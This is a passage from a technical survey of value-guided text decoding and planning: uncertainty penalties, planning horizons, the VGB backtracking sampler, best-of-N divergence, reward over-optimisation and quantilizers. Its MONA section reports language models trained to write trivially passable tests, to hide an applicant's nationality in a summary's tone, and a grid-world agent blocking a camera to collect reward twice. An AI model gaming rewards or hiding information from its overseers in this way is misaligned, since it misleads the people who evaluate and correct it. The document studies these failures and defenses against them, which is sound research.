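Pessimism can also leave the decoder with no answer to choose. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study systems that must pick a good answer from several samples, each either good or bad. Their pessimistic rule considers every reward function that both fits the training data and rates at least one sample as good. It then gives each answer the lowest reward that any of these functions assigns it, so it can rate every answer as bad.

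In their counterexample, each question has two possible answers, A and B. On every question except one, A is certainly good and B may be good or bad. On the exceptional question, B is certainly good and A may be good or bad. Nobody knows which question is the exception. For a question that was not in the training data, one plausible reward function accepts only A, and another accepts only B. The lowest plausible reward is therefore 0 for both answers, even though at least one of them is good.

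Judging by the worst case gives an unlikely possibility as much weight as a likely one. With enough training data, a new question is very unlikely to be the exception, so A is almost certainly good. A rule that weighted possibilities by their probability would select A.

Hanneke and colleagues replace the pessimistic rule with a tournament. A learned comparator judges every pair of answers, and the system returns the answer with the most wins. If the comparator is right about every pair of one good and one bad answer, the winner must be good, because with D bad answers, each good answer wins at least D times and each bad one at most D − 1 times. A tournament among 16 answers takes 120 comparisons.

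Pessimism does work in another of their examples, where the possible answers have a fixed order and, on each question, all the answers up to some unknown point are good. If at least one sampled answer is good, the sampled answer that comes earliest in that order must be good, and the pessimistic rule selects it. Pessimism works only when there is at least one option that every plausible reward function accepts.

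A text decoder with a MOReL-style cut-off can fail in the same way. If all 16 candidates are unfamiliar, the cut-off sends them all to the bad end state, and the decoder has no basis for choosing among them. It then needs a fallback, such as ranking them by mean score or dropping the critic and using repeated sampling for that problem. A gradual penalty avoids this because it still ranks the candidates when all are uncertain.

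### Choosing the sign

The right sign depends on what a wrong choice costs and whether the system will learn of it.

| Decision | What to do with uncertain candidates |
|---|---|
| Return one answer, with no checker | Penalise them, because the user receives the error |
| Take an action that can't be undone | Penalise them, more heavily if the possible damage is greater |
| Keep one prefix per step, with no backtracking | Penalise them, because every later step continues from the choice |
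| Keep several prefixes, with a checker at the end | Give them some of the places, for example by Thompson sampling |
| Choose which texts to label for retraining | Favour them, because the labels correct the critic |

A single system may need both a bonus and a penalty for uncertainty. It can reserve some places for uncertain prefixes during the search, then penalise uncertain answers when choosing which to return. None of the language-model experiments described here compared a bonus with a penalty in the same search, so a developer has to test this combination.

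The saved candidates from the disagreement test can provide a starting value for λ. The developer takes the candidates near the top of the ranking, where a penalty could change the choice, and fits

measured success rate = a + b · (mean score) + c · u

The best λ for a single, final choice is then about −c/b. If c is clearly negative, uncertain candidates turn out worse than their scores suggest, and the decoder should penalise them. If c is positive, their scores tend to be too low, and a penalty would discard good text. If c is close to zero, λ should be zero.

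## How far to look ahead and how often to consult the critic

A penalty or bonus for uncertainty changes which candidate the decoder picks. The developer also controls how much text the base model writes before each choice and how many choices the decoder makes. In reinforcement learning, the usual advice is to plan only a few steps ahead, because the errors of a learned transition model compound. That reason doesn't apply to plain text, but a critic's errors can also compound with each decision that depends on its scores.

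### Why planners stopped looking far ahead

Suppose a transition model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets 50 steps in a row right only 61% of the time. After one wrong prediction, every later prediction starts from a state that the robot isn't in.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a short horizon also prevents a kind of overfitting. They distinguish two discount factors. The task's discount factor, γ_eval, determines how good a policy really is. The other, γ, is a setting of the planner, which looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, called the effective horizon.

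If the rewards are fixed, the number of policies that could be optimal under some transition model grows with the discount factor γ. At γ = 0 there is only one such policy, which takes the largest immediate reward in every state. For a problem with ten states and two actions, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner with a long horizon therefore has more ways to pick a policy that looks good only because the transition model is wrong.

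If the transition model comes from n observations of each action in each state, the planner's loss is, with probability at least 1 − η, no more than

R_max · [1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)] + 2R_max/(1 − γ)² · √(ln(2·S·A·N/η)/2n)

Here R_max is the largest reward per step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term bounds the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it falls as γ rises. The second bounds the loss from errors in the transition model, and it rises with γ but shrinks with more data. The bound is too loose for choosing γ. With γ_eval = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the first term alone is 90, while the largest possible loss is 100.

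The predicted pattern appeared in experiments. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size with γ_eval = 0.99 and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short recordings of random behaviour. The best γ averaged less than 0.7 and rose with the amount of data.

One of their tests used an exact simulator, which makes it more relevant to text. The planner was UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, and it earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth. The best depth increased as the number of simulated runs per move rose from 5,000 to 100,000. So even with exact transitions, a planner can look too far ahead for the number of samples it draws. With enough samples, the only benefit of a shorter horizon is that it saves computation, and the plan may be worse. Jiang, Singh and Tewari study this loss in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*.

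### Short rollouts from real states

A short horizon is a problem if the task is long. Janner and colleagues avoided this by starting their k-step rollouts from states the robot had actually visited, because many short rollouts from different points can together cover a long task.

Their bound on the difference between the predicted and real return simplifies to

2r_max/(1 − γ) · [γ^k · ε_π/(1 − γ) + k · ε_m′]

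where ε_π measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m′ is the transition model's error under the new policy. The first term falls with k because longer rollouts depend less on the old policy's behaviour. The second rises with k because each simulated step adds error. Going from no simulation to a single step improves the bound only if ε_m′ is smaller than ε_π.

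An earlier version of the bound assumed that ε_m′ was the original error plus 2ε_π. This sum is always more than ε_π, so under that bound it was best not to use the transition model. The measured error grew more slowly than the assumption implied, which justified short rollouts.

On the Hopper robot, the best schedule started with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps during training. Keeping them at one step retained much of the benefit. The transition model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on them did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. With short rollouts, a four-legged robot performed as well after 300,000 real steps as it did after 3 million with a standard algorithm that used no transition model.

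The right lookahead length can also vary within a task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets it for each state, using a learned estimate of how much error the transition model accumulates near that state, and reports more efficient learning than its baselines.

### A formula for the safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how long a horizon can be before serious exploitation becomes possible. It ignores small reversals and counts a pair of policies only if the real and learned transition models rank them in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. Let δ be the largest error of the transition model for any state and action. The error is measured as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such pair exists as long as the effective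 horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A transition error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.001 gives about 33, so the transition model has to be ten times as accurate for the planner to look three times as far ahead. A tolerance of 1 is also fairly loose, since no policy can earn more than 11 over 11 steps.

The paper proves that the bound is tight, meaning that a longer horizon is unsafe for some pair of transition models. But δ depends only on the transition model's worst prediction. If the model is certain about one outcome and wrong, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is two steps, however accurate its other predictions are. Many systems will therefore plan safely well beyond the limit.

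In plain text generation, δ is zero and the formula sets no limit on the horizon. It does apply to an agent that must predict the replies of outside tools. If the largest error in those predictions were 0.2, the safe horizon would be about three steps. The theorem also assumes that the rewards are correct, so it doesn't show how far to trust a critic.

### Three meanings of "horizon" in text

For a text generator, "horizon" can mean how far the base model writes before the critic scores the result, how many decisions the critic makes, or how much text remains for the critic to predict. The table shows these quantities for the ten-step example with 16 candidates per decision.

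| Decoder | Steps written before scoring | Decisions | Steps left to predict at the first decision | Steps written in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose after every step | 1 | 10 | 9 | 160 |
| Write three steps ahead, keep only the first | 3 | 10 | 7 | 432 |
| Choose after every five steps | 5 | 2 | 5 | 160 |
| Best-of-16 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 160 |

A planner that writes further ahead relies less on the critic, because more of the solution is already written when the critic scores it. Looking further ahead adds no transition errors in plain text, and it generally helped in the robot experiments with perfect dynamics.

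If the decoder discards the continuation and keeps only its first step, looking ahead adds sampling noise. At a true success probability of 0.5, it takes 25 completions per candidate to match a critic with an error of 0.1. This is probably why UCT did worse at greater depths when it had few samples. A decoder that keeps the whole continuation doesn't have this problem, because it scores the text it will use.

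The advice for text is therefore to limit how many decisions the critic makes, rather than how long the rollouts are. But the base model must then write longer stretches without the critic's help. Suppose a single bad step always makes the solution wrong, and the critic picks a bad candidate 5% of the time when a viable one is available. The table shows the chance of a correct solution when the base model writes a viable step 80% or 50% of the time.

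| Steps per decision | Decisions | Viable steps 80% of the time | Viable steps 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 5 | 77% | 74% |
| 5 | 2 | 90% | 14% |
| 10 | 1 | 80% | 1% |

The decoder should choose after every five steps with the stronger base model but after every two with the weaker one, because 16 five-step blocks from the weaker model often include no viable block. In practice, the 5% would also vary with block length. A longer block leaves less for the critic to predict, but it also means more bad candidates for each viable one.

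Rohatgi and colleagues varied the block length in a test of balancing brackets. They trained a small language model on strings that mostly used square brackets, then asked it to complete a string that began with 16 round ones. Without a critic, the model succeeded 2.8% of the time. They trained a critic on 10,000 completions of the same prefix. The table shows results for 3,000 completions of 17 tokens each, with 32 candidates per decision.

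| Tokens per decision | Correct, drawing in proportion to score | Correct, taking the highest score | Distinct correct answers, taking the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6% | 92.6% | 1 |
| 2 | 59.6% | 93.6% | 2 |
| 4 | 64.5% | 92.4% | 25 |
| 8 | 69.3% | 89.9% | 70 |
| 16 | 58.0% | 58.4% | 130 |

When the decoder drew candidates in proportion to their scores, an intermediate block length was best, as in the calculation. The best length fell to four tokens with 16 candidates and to one token with 8. When the decoder took the highest-scoring candidate instead, making fewer decisions didn't improve accuracy but produced more varied answers. This critic had trained on the same prefix it was tested on, so its top choice was probably more reliable than it would be on new problems.

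### How small errors build up

Rohatgi and colleagues also show with a simple example how errors accumulate when a critic reweights every token. The base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a text is correct if it contains no c. Sampling exactly from the correct texts would give a and b equally often. Suppose the critic scores every prefix correctly except those ending in a, which it overrates by a factor of 1 + ε.

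At each position, the decoder then picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε). For ε = 0.1, that is 52.4% instead of 50%. In a text of 400 tokens, the expected number of a's rises from 200 to about 210, with a standard deviation of 10, and the total variation distance between the decoder's output and the exact distribution is about 0.37. At 10,000 tokens, the excess is 238 against a standard deviation of 50, and the distance is about 0.98, so the two distributions hardly overlap. The distance grows because the excess is proportional to the length, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root.

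The critic overrates no prefix by more than 10%, even one made up entirely of a's. The intermediate values cancel only if the score of each prefix equals the average score of its one-token extensions, as it does with an exact critic. Here, after an a, the critic's score is 10% too high but the average over the extensions is only 5% too high, so the errors accumulate.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors don't build up if the critic is consistent, meaning it is the exact value function for some other reward. A critic calculated from the ratio of two language models' probabilities is automatically consistent, but one fitted by regression usually isn't.

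Consulting the critic less often also helps. If the decoder reweights complete blocks of 20 tokens, it uses the critic for 20 choices instead of 400, and the distance falls from 0.37 to about 0.08. But only about one block in 3,300 contains no c, so the decoder would have to draw thousands of candidates for each block.

Every text in this example is still correct, because the critic scores any prefix that contains a c as zero. The error changes only the mix of correct texts. That matters to an operator who wants to preserve the base model's variety or style, but not to someone who needs a single valid proof.

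### A critic that is one step late

In the second example, the error does reduce the reward. The base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. If β is one divided by the length of the text, the ideal decoder writes a 1 about 73% of the time. Suppose the critic instead gives each prefix the correct value for the prefix one token shorter. Both possible next tokens then get the same score, so guidance has no effect and the decoder writes a 1 only half the time.

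The critic's scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two, but they contain the missing information only after the decoder has committed to the token. Real critics may have a similar delay, for example if an error in a line of code is easy to recognise only once the line is complete. A decoder that can delete text could still use the late score.

### VGB, a decoder that can delete text

Rohatgi and colleagues propose such a decoder, called VGB, which stands for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It moves through the tree of possible texts as follows:

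1. Start with an empty answer.
2. Give each possible next token a weight equal to the base model's probability for it times the critic's score for the longer prefix.
3. Give the option of deleting the last token a weight equal to the critic's score for the current prefix.
4. With probability one half, do nothing. Otherwise, choose one of these options at random in proportion to its weight.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of moves. Return the text if it is complete, or start again if it isn't.

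The pauses in the fourth step are needed only for the mathematical proof. The rest differs from ordinary token reweighting only by the option to delete.

With an exact critic, the weights for continuing add up to the weight for deleting, so the decoder goes back half the time. The decoder goes back more often when the critic overrates a prefix. In the ten-step example, it chose a candidate with a score of 0.63 and a true probability of 0.45. If the critic is right about the steps that follow, their weights add up to 0.45, and VGB deletes the bad choice with probability 0.63/(0.63 + 0.45), or 58%. With the delayed critic, VGB deletes a 0 with probability 65% and a 1 with probability 41%, so the late score now makes the decoder more likely to keep the right token.

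The final distribution is correct even if the intermediate scores are wrong. If we multiply all the weights at a prefix by the base model's probability of writing that prefix, the weight for moving from a prefix s to a longer prefix s′ becomes p(s′) times the score of s′, and the weight for moving back is the same. In the long run, a random walk whose weights are equal in both directions visits each text in proportion to the total weight of the moves out of it. A finished text has only one move out, with weight p(y) times its final score. If the final score is exactly exp(r/β), the walk therefore visits finished texts in the target proportions, and errors in the critic's intermediate scores affect only how long this takes.

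### What the guarantees require

VGB's strongest guarantee applies if every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε_V of the true value and the score of every finished text is exact. For texts of H tokens, VGB then takes on the order of H² · (1 + ε_V)⁴ moves to get close to the target distribution. A run of that length ends at a finished text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε_V)H), so VGB may need about H runs, or on the order of H³ moves in total. A modification can reduce the total to the order of H².

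These numbers make VGB impractical for long texts if each move is one token. For 400 tokens, H² is 160,000 and H³ is 64 million. VGB is more practical if each move is a whole reasoning step. A ten-step solution would then take about 100 moves, but with 16 new candidates per move, the base model would write as much text as 160 complete answers from repeated sampling.

A second guarantee holds even if some scores are far off and the final scores aren't exact. It requires the ratio of the critic's score to the true value, and the inverse ratio, to each average at most 1 + ε_V over prefixes of target texts. For most target texts, this limits how far VGB's probability of producing the text can fall below the correct one. The limit is weak in practice, because with ten steps and ε_V = 0.1 it allows a probability about 5,800 times too low and covers only 90% of the target distribution.

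Ordinary training doesn't ensure either condition. Regression keeps the average squared error low on the base model's own texts, but the guarantees concern ratios on the texts that guidance should produce. In one counterexample, only one of 2^40 possible texts is correct. A critic that scores every prefix up to the halfway point as zero is never wrong by more than one in a million, yet it provides no guidance for the first 20 tokens.

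The proof also suggests a remedy, which is to add a constant to every score. If no score is wrong by more than a fixed fraction of the base model's success rate on the prompt, adding that amount is enough to satisfy the second condition. The decoder then no longer rules out a prefix because its score is zero.

### How VGB performed

In the experiments, VGB stops at the first finished text instead of running for a fixed number of moves. This saves time but can bias the output.

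On the bracket task, 93.2% of VGB's answers were correct, compared with 58.0% for token reweighting, and both methods found a similar number of distinct correct answers (137 and 132). VGB needed 393 moves on average to write 17 tokens. A version with momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, needed 78 and got 96.4% right. But Rohatgi and colleagues found that the momentum version matched the target distribution no more closely than token reweighting did.

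That check covered 12 prefixes where the base model succeeds between 1% and 10% of the time. VGB was closer to the target than token reweighting on all 12. On 10 of them, it also needed fewer steps than drawing complete texts until one was correct, but it never saved much more than half the steps. So when a checker is available, repeated sampling is a strong alternative even on problems the base model usually fails.

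In another task, a trained critic showed the same delay. The text was made of groups of four or five tokens. The critic soon learned to recognise a bad group once it was complete, but could not do so even one token earlier. Token reweighting therefore makes the wrong choice in half of the groups. VGB found correct texts faster than token reweighting, and its advantage grew with the length of the text.

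The tests with pretrained language models are less conclusive. When a model with 0.5 billion parameters generated test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the target distribution of lengths better than token reweighting did, by about two standard errors, but the two methods did not clearly differ in the types of data or the number of distinct tests. When the task was to write a sentence without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent across a wide range of settings.

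VGB's advantage also depends on the critic. On the Python task, it was more accurate than token reweighting when the critic averaged the language model's internal states over the answer so far, but not when it used only the state at the last token. No generated answer was longer than 50 tokens, so the tests don't show whether backtracking is worth the extra computation on long mathematical solutions.

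### Shortening the horizon during training

A developer can also shorten the horizon of the training objective, so that the system never learns to plan for distant rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes this to protect against reward hacks that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows from it. The proposed method rewards an action only for its immediate result, plus an approval score based on how useful an overseer thinks the action will be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only those the overseer expects to work.

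In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but overly simple tests, which poor code could pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on hidden tests. Both models received the same feedback at each step, but the one trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward and did better on the hidden tests.

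In another test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. Nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training led the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and its accuracy was about the best possible without knowing the applicant's nationality.

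The approval score must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the result as the approval score, the model again hid nationality in its summaries. A critic for value-guided decoding also learns from outcomes, in its case those of the base model's completions, so choosing one step at a time doesn't give a decoder MONA's protection. If simple tests usually lead to code that passes, the critic will score simple tests highly, and the decoder will choose them. A process reward model trained on people's judgements of each step would be closer to MONA's approval score.

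The drawback is that MONA can't discover good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. They considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as code that returns the expected answer for each known test.

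An intermediate planning horizon can solve a task without leading to reward hacking. In a small grid world, an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. With accurate approval scores, an agent that optimised one step at a time did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With noisy approval scores, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to solve the task, but a range of horizons still worked without producing the hack. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately.

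## How hard to search and how close to stay to the base model

Block length sets how often the decoder uses the critic to choose between candidates. The developer also decides how strongly each choice favours the highest score. With 16 candidates, a decoder can take the highest-scoring one, pick at random among the top few, or only drop the lowest-scoring ones. Stronger selection moves the output further from what the base model would write, and usually further from the text on which the critic was accurate.

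### Familiar trajectories in robot planning

Roboticists tried keeping the planner close to familiar behaviour before anyone used this approach to steer text. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) starts with a simulated chemical reactor controlled by three valves. The planner had to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. Its plan worked in the learned transition model, but applying it to the reactor pushed the pressure above the 300-kilopascal limit.

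Their remedy uses a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove random noise from its training examples. They train it on the same recordings as the transition model. If g(x) is the network's cleaned-up version of a short stretch x of the plan, the planner maximises

predicted return − α · (sum of ‖g(x) − x‖² over the stretches of the plan)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The network barely changes a familiar stretch but pulls an unfamiliar one towards the training data, so the penalty is large where the transition model has seen little.

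On the running robot HalfCheetah, the penalty raised the average return of a sampling-based planner from 10,955 to 12,967, with standard deviations of about 3,000. A gradient-based planner failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it. On a simple pole-balancing task, the penalty made no difference because the planner already stayed within the data.

The autoencoder is also a learned network, so a planner might exploit its errors too. Boney and colleagues argue that it won't, because a denoising autoencoder learns the gradient of the data's log-probability directly. But the penalty they used is only the size of the autoencoder's correction, so a strange trajectory that the network leaves unchanged would not be penalized.

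They also compare their penalty with earlier penalties that limit the KL divergence between action distributions. This keeps each action ordinary, but a series of ordinary actions can still lead to an unfamiliar state.

### The base model as a measure of familiarity

A text generator needs no extra network to measure how familiar a text is, because the base model already gives every text a probability. Candidates drawn from the base model already appear in proportion to that probability, so a decoder that also adds log-probability to their scores counts familiarity twice.

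Text with high probability under the base model can still fool the critic. Suppose the base model makes the same algebra mistake in 10% of its solutions and the critic rates those solutions highest. A decoder that samples only from those solutions has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3 nats, from the base model, and every answer is wrong. Raw log-probability also depends heavily on length. A 400-token answer usually has about twice the negative log-probability of a 200-token one, so a fixed log-probability threshold would mostly reject long answers.

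### The KL divergence of best-of-N

Rank the base model's possible answers by score, and let u be the share of them that score below a given answer. For one random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of N answers has density N · u^(N−1), so best-of-N makes an answer at rank u more likely by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over the winners. Since log u averages −1/N for the winners, the result is

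log N − (N − 1)/N

This is exact if no two answers tie. Ties make the divergence smaller, so in general the formula is an upper limit.

One choice among 16 therefore adds at most 1.84 nats of divergence from the base model. Over the ten steps in the example, that adds up to at most about 18 nats. Best-of-N with whole answers would need about 250 million answers to reach that divergence, but the ten-step search generates only as much text as 16 whole answers. A developer who measures search by the amount of text generated will miss this difference.

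Two decoders can diverge equally from the base model but do different amounts of harm. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers use a certain greeting, and another 1% contain an error that the critic misses. A decoder that always picks answers with the greeting and one that always picks answers with the error both diverge from the base model by 4.6 nats, but only the second makes the answers worse.

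### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised against them. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward under best-of-N followed

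R = d · (a − b · d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. The team chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. The ten-step search, at up to 18 nats, lies well outside that range.

Larger reward models and more data gave higher peaks in true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the search, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

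Gao and colleagues also trained the language model by reinforcement learning. This took far more KL divergence from the base model than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so they advise against comparing different methods by their divergence. Adding a KL penalty during training had the same effect as stopping earlier and gave no higher true reward at a given divergence, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

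Noise that is the same size for every score can't explain the decline in true reward. If true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward always rises with the score.

### How much search the training data supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, no method can raise the average reward by more than

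σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first term limits the gain possible at a given divergence. The second reflects the data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and the method has no information about the rest.

The best budget is therefore close to log(pM), so it grows by about 0.69 nats when the data doubles. For best-of-N, that means roughly twice as many candidates. If the same rule held for the ten-step search, doubling the data would justify raising the number of candidates per step only from 16 to 17.

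In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best true reward over all tested N closely followed √(log M) (R² = 0.992). Log M fitted nearly as well (0.990), while √M (0.803) and M (0.571) fitted much worse. So returns to data clearly diminish, but the exact formula is less certain.

Aouad and colleagues picked the best N for each dataset after seeing the results, so they didn't test whether log(pM) predicts the best N. Their theory explains why gains stop, but not why quality falls. Its ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected reward given the data, and more search against such a proxy never lowers the expected reward.

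### Inference-time pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study what a decoder can guarantee when the critic is known only to be accurate on average. Let ε² be the critic's mean squared error on the base model's answers. Let C measure how far the base model is from a better system that the decoder should match. C is the ratio of an answer's probability under the better system to its probability under the base model, averaged over the better system's answers. If the better system gives only correct answers and the base model is right 20% of the time, C is 5.

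Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of the better system by at most

C/N + √N · ε

The first term accounts for the risk that none of the N answers is good enough, and the second for the critic's errors. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as it is under the base model, so the mean squared error on the answers it picks is at most N · ε². With C = 5 and ε = 0.01, the sum is lowest at N = 100, where it is 0.15. At N = 10,000 it reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

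The same argument gives no useful bound for the ten-step search, because that search can make a text up to 16^10 times as likely as it is under the base model. The error term becomes 16^5 · ε, or about a million times ε.

No method can guarantee a shortfall much below √C · ε, which is 0.022 in this example. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can miss this limit however well the developer tunes N. Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, reaches it up to a constant. It multiplies the base model's probability for an answer by

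max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where β is a setting, and λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. In practice the decoder:

1. Draws N answers and scores them.
2. Finds the λ at which the average weight is 1.
3. Goes through the answers in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Returns the first answer it accepts.

The weight grows linearly with the score, whereas under the standard KL objective it grows as exp(score/β). For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.125, the cutoff λ is 0.5. The decoder then never returns an answer from the lower half, and the highest-scoring answers become four times as likely as under the base model. Increasing the number of samples N only brings the output closer to this fixed distribution, so the guarantee doesn't weaken.

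The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

| Reward model | Inference-time pessimism | Best of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +5.6 | +4.1 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.0 | +12.1 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +12.4 | +13.1 |

Pessimism prevented the damage done by the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison favours pessimism, because the team used the best β for each case but fixed N at 8,192. *From Curiosity to Caution* calls the method overly conservative because it penalises all unusual answers equally and struggles to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. The paper's own remedy is a penalty based on the critic's uncertainty.

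### Why two analyses of best-of-N disagree

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, proving that best-of-N with a well-tuned N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The two papers use different measures of both the critic's error and the decoder's success.

Huang and colleagues measure how far the critic's scores are from the true rewards, and they aim for a high average reward. Sriraman and Block instead count how often the critic puts two of the base model's answers in the wrong order. They aim for a high win rate, the share of comparisons in which the decoder's answer beats one from the base model. They argue that developers usually train reward models on comparisons, and that multiplying all the scores by ten changes the squared error but not which answer wins.

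Beating the base model more often can conflict with raising the average reward. Suppose 99% of the base model's answers have true rewards spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.51, and 1% are brilliant, with a reward of 1. A critic that orders the ordinary answers perfectly but puts the brilliant ones last misorders only about 2% of pairs. With this critic, best-of-16 beats the base model in about 93% of comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower because it almost never returns a brilliant answer.

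For answers that are either right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and both papers find best-of-N close to optimal with a suitable N. Their dispute therefore matters little for mathematics with an answer key. For open-ended writing, win rate is a reasonable measure if users only need the better of two replies. It is a poor guide if a few replies could do great harm, because a disastrous loss lowers it no more than a narrow one.

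In both analyses, a large N can make the results worse, and both start from the critic's error on the base model's own texts. Neither gives a useful guarantee for a search that makes many choices in a row.

### Adapting to the scores for each prompt

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose between optimism and pessimism separately for each prompt, based on how the critic's scores are distributed near the maximum of 1. Their analysis favours caution when many answers score close to 1, and strong selection when high scores are rare, because a cautious rule would then seldom pick the few good answers.

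They sort the scores from highest to lowest as r₁, r₂ and so on, and estimate

κ = average of log((1 − r_(K+1))/(1 − r_i)) over the K highest scores

A large κ means that many scores are close to the maximum. The method then blends exponential weights, as in the KL objective, with linear weights, and gives the linear weights more influence as κ rises.

The experiments used three language models and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 answers per prompt. Best-of-N improved and then typically declined, while the pessimistic method stopped improving early. The adaptive method generally reached a higher peak than the pessimistic one without declining later.

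The pessimistic method may be stronger than this suggests. Hsu and colleagues describe its weights as proportional to the score, without the cut-off λ. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, such weights can at most double an answer's probability. If the experiments used this form, the early plateau is partly due to leaving out λ.

The distribution of scores also doesn't show whether the scores are right. Many scores near 1 may mean that the problem is easy and most answers are correct, or that the critic rates everything highly. The estimate is noisy, and the team warns about using it with fewer than 50 samples. With 16 candidates per step, it would be based on the four or five highest scores.

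### When a KL limit gives no protection

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when the probability of very rare texts changes enormously. This matters if the critic's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with such errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high score under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. It also finds that with light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty makes the optimal policy arbitrarily useful.

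Suppose the chance that the critic overrates a text by more than s is 1/s². Texts overrated by more than a million then have a total probability of one in a trillion, and are overrated by two million on average. A decoder that raises their total probability to one in a thousand, keeping their relative proportions, increases its average score by about 2,000 with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.02 nats. The other 99.9% of its output stays the same. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.2.

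Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found the score distributions consistent with light tails. A critic that outputs a probability is safe from this failure, since it can't overrate anything by more than 1. The risk is greater for a reward model with unbounded scores, or for a decoder that uses the log-odds of the critic's probability.

Over-optimisation can happen even when errors have light tails. In the earlier example with familiar and unfamiliar candidates, more search led to worse choices even though all the errors were normally distributed. *Best-of-Tails* uses "heavy tail" differently, to describe scores crowded below a fixed maximum rather than extreme errors.

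### Quantilizers

A more direct protection is to limit how much more likely any single text can become than under the base model. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed doing this with a quantilizer, which ranks the base distribution's options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market, with a goal that doesn't consider whether it causes a crash.

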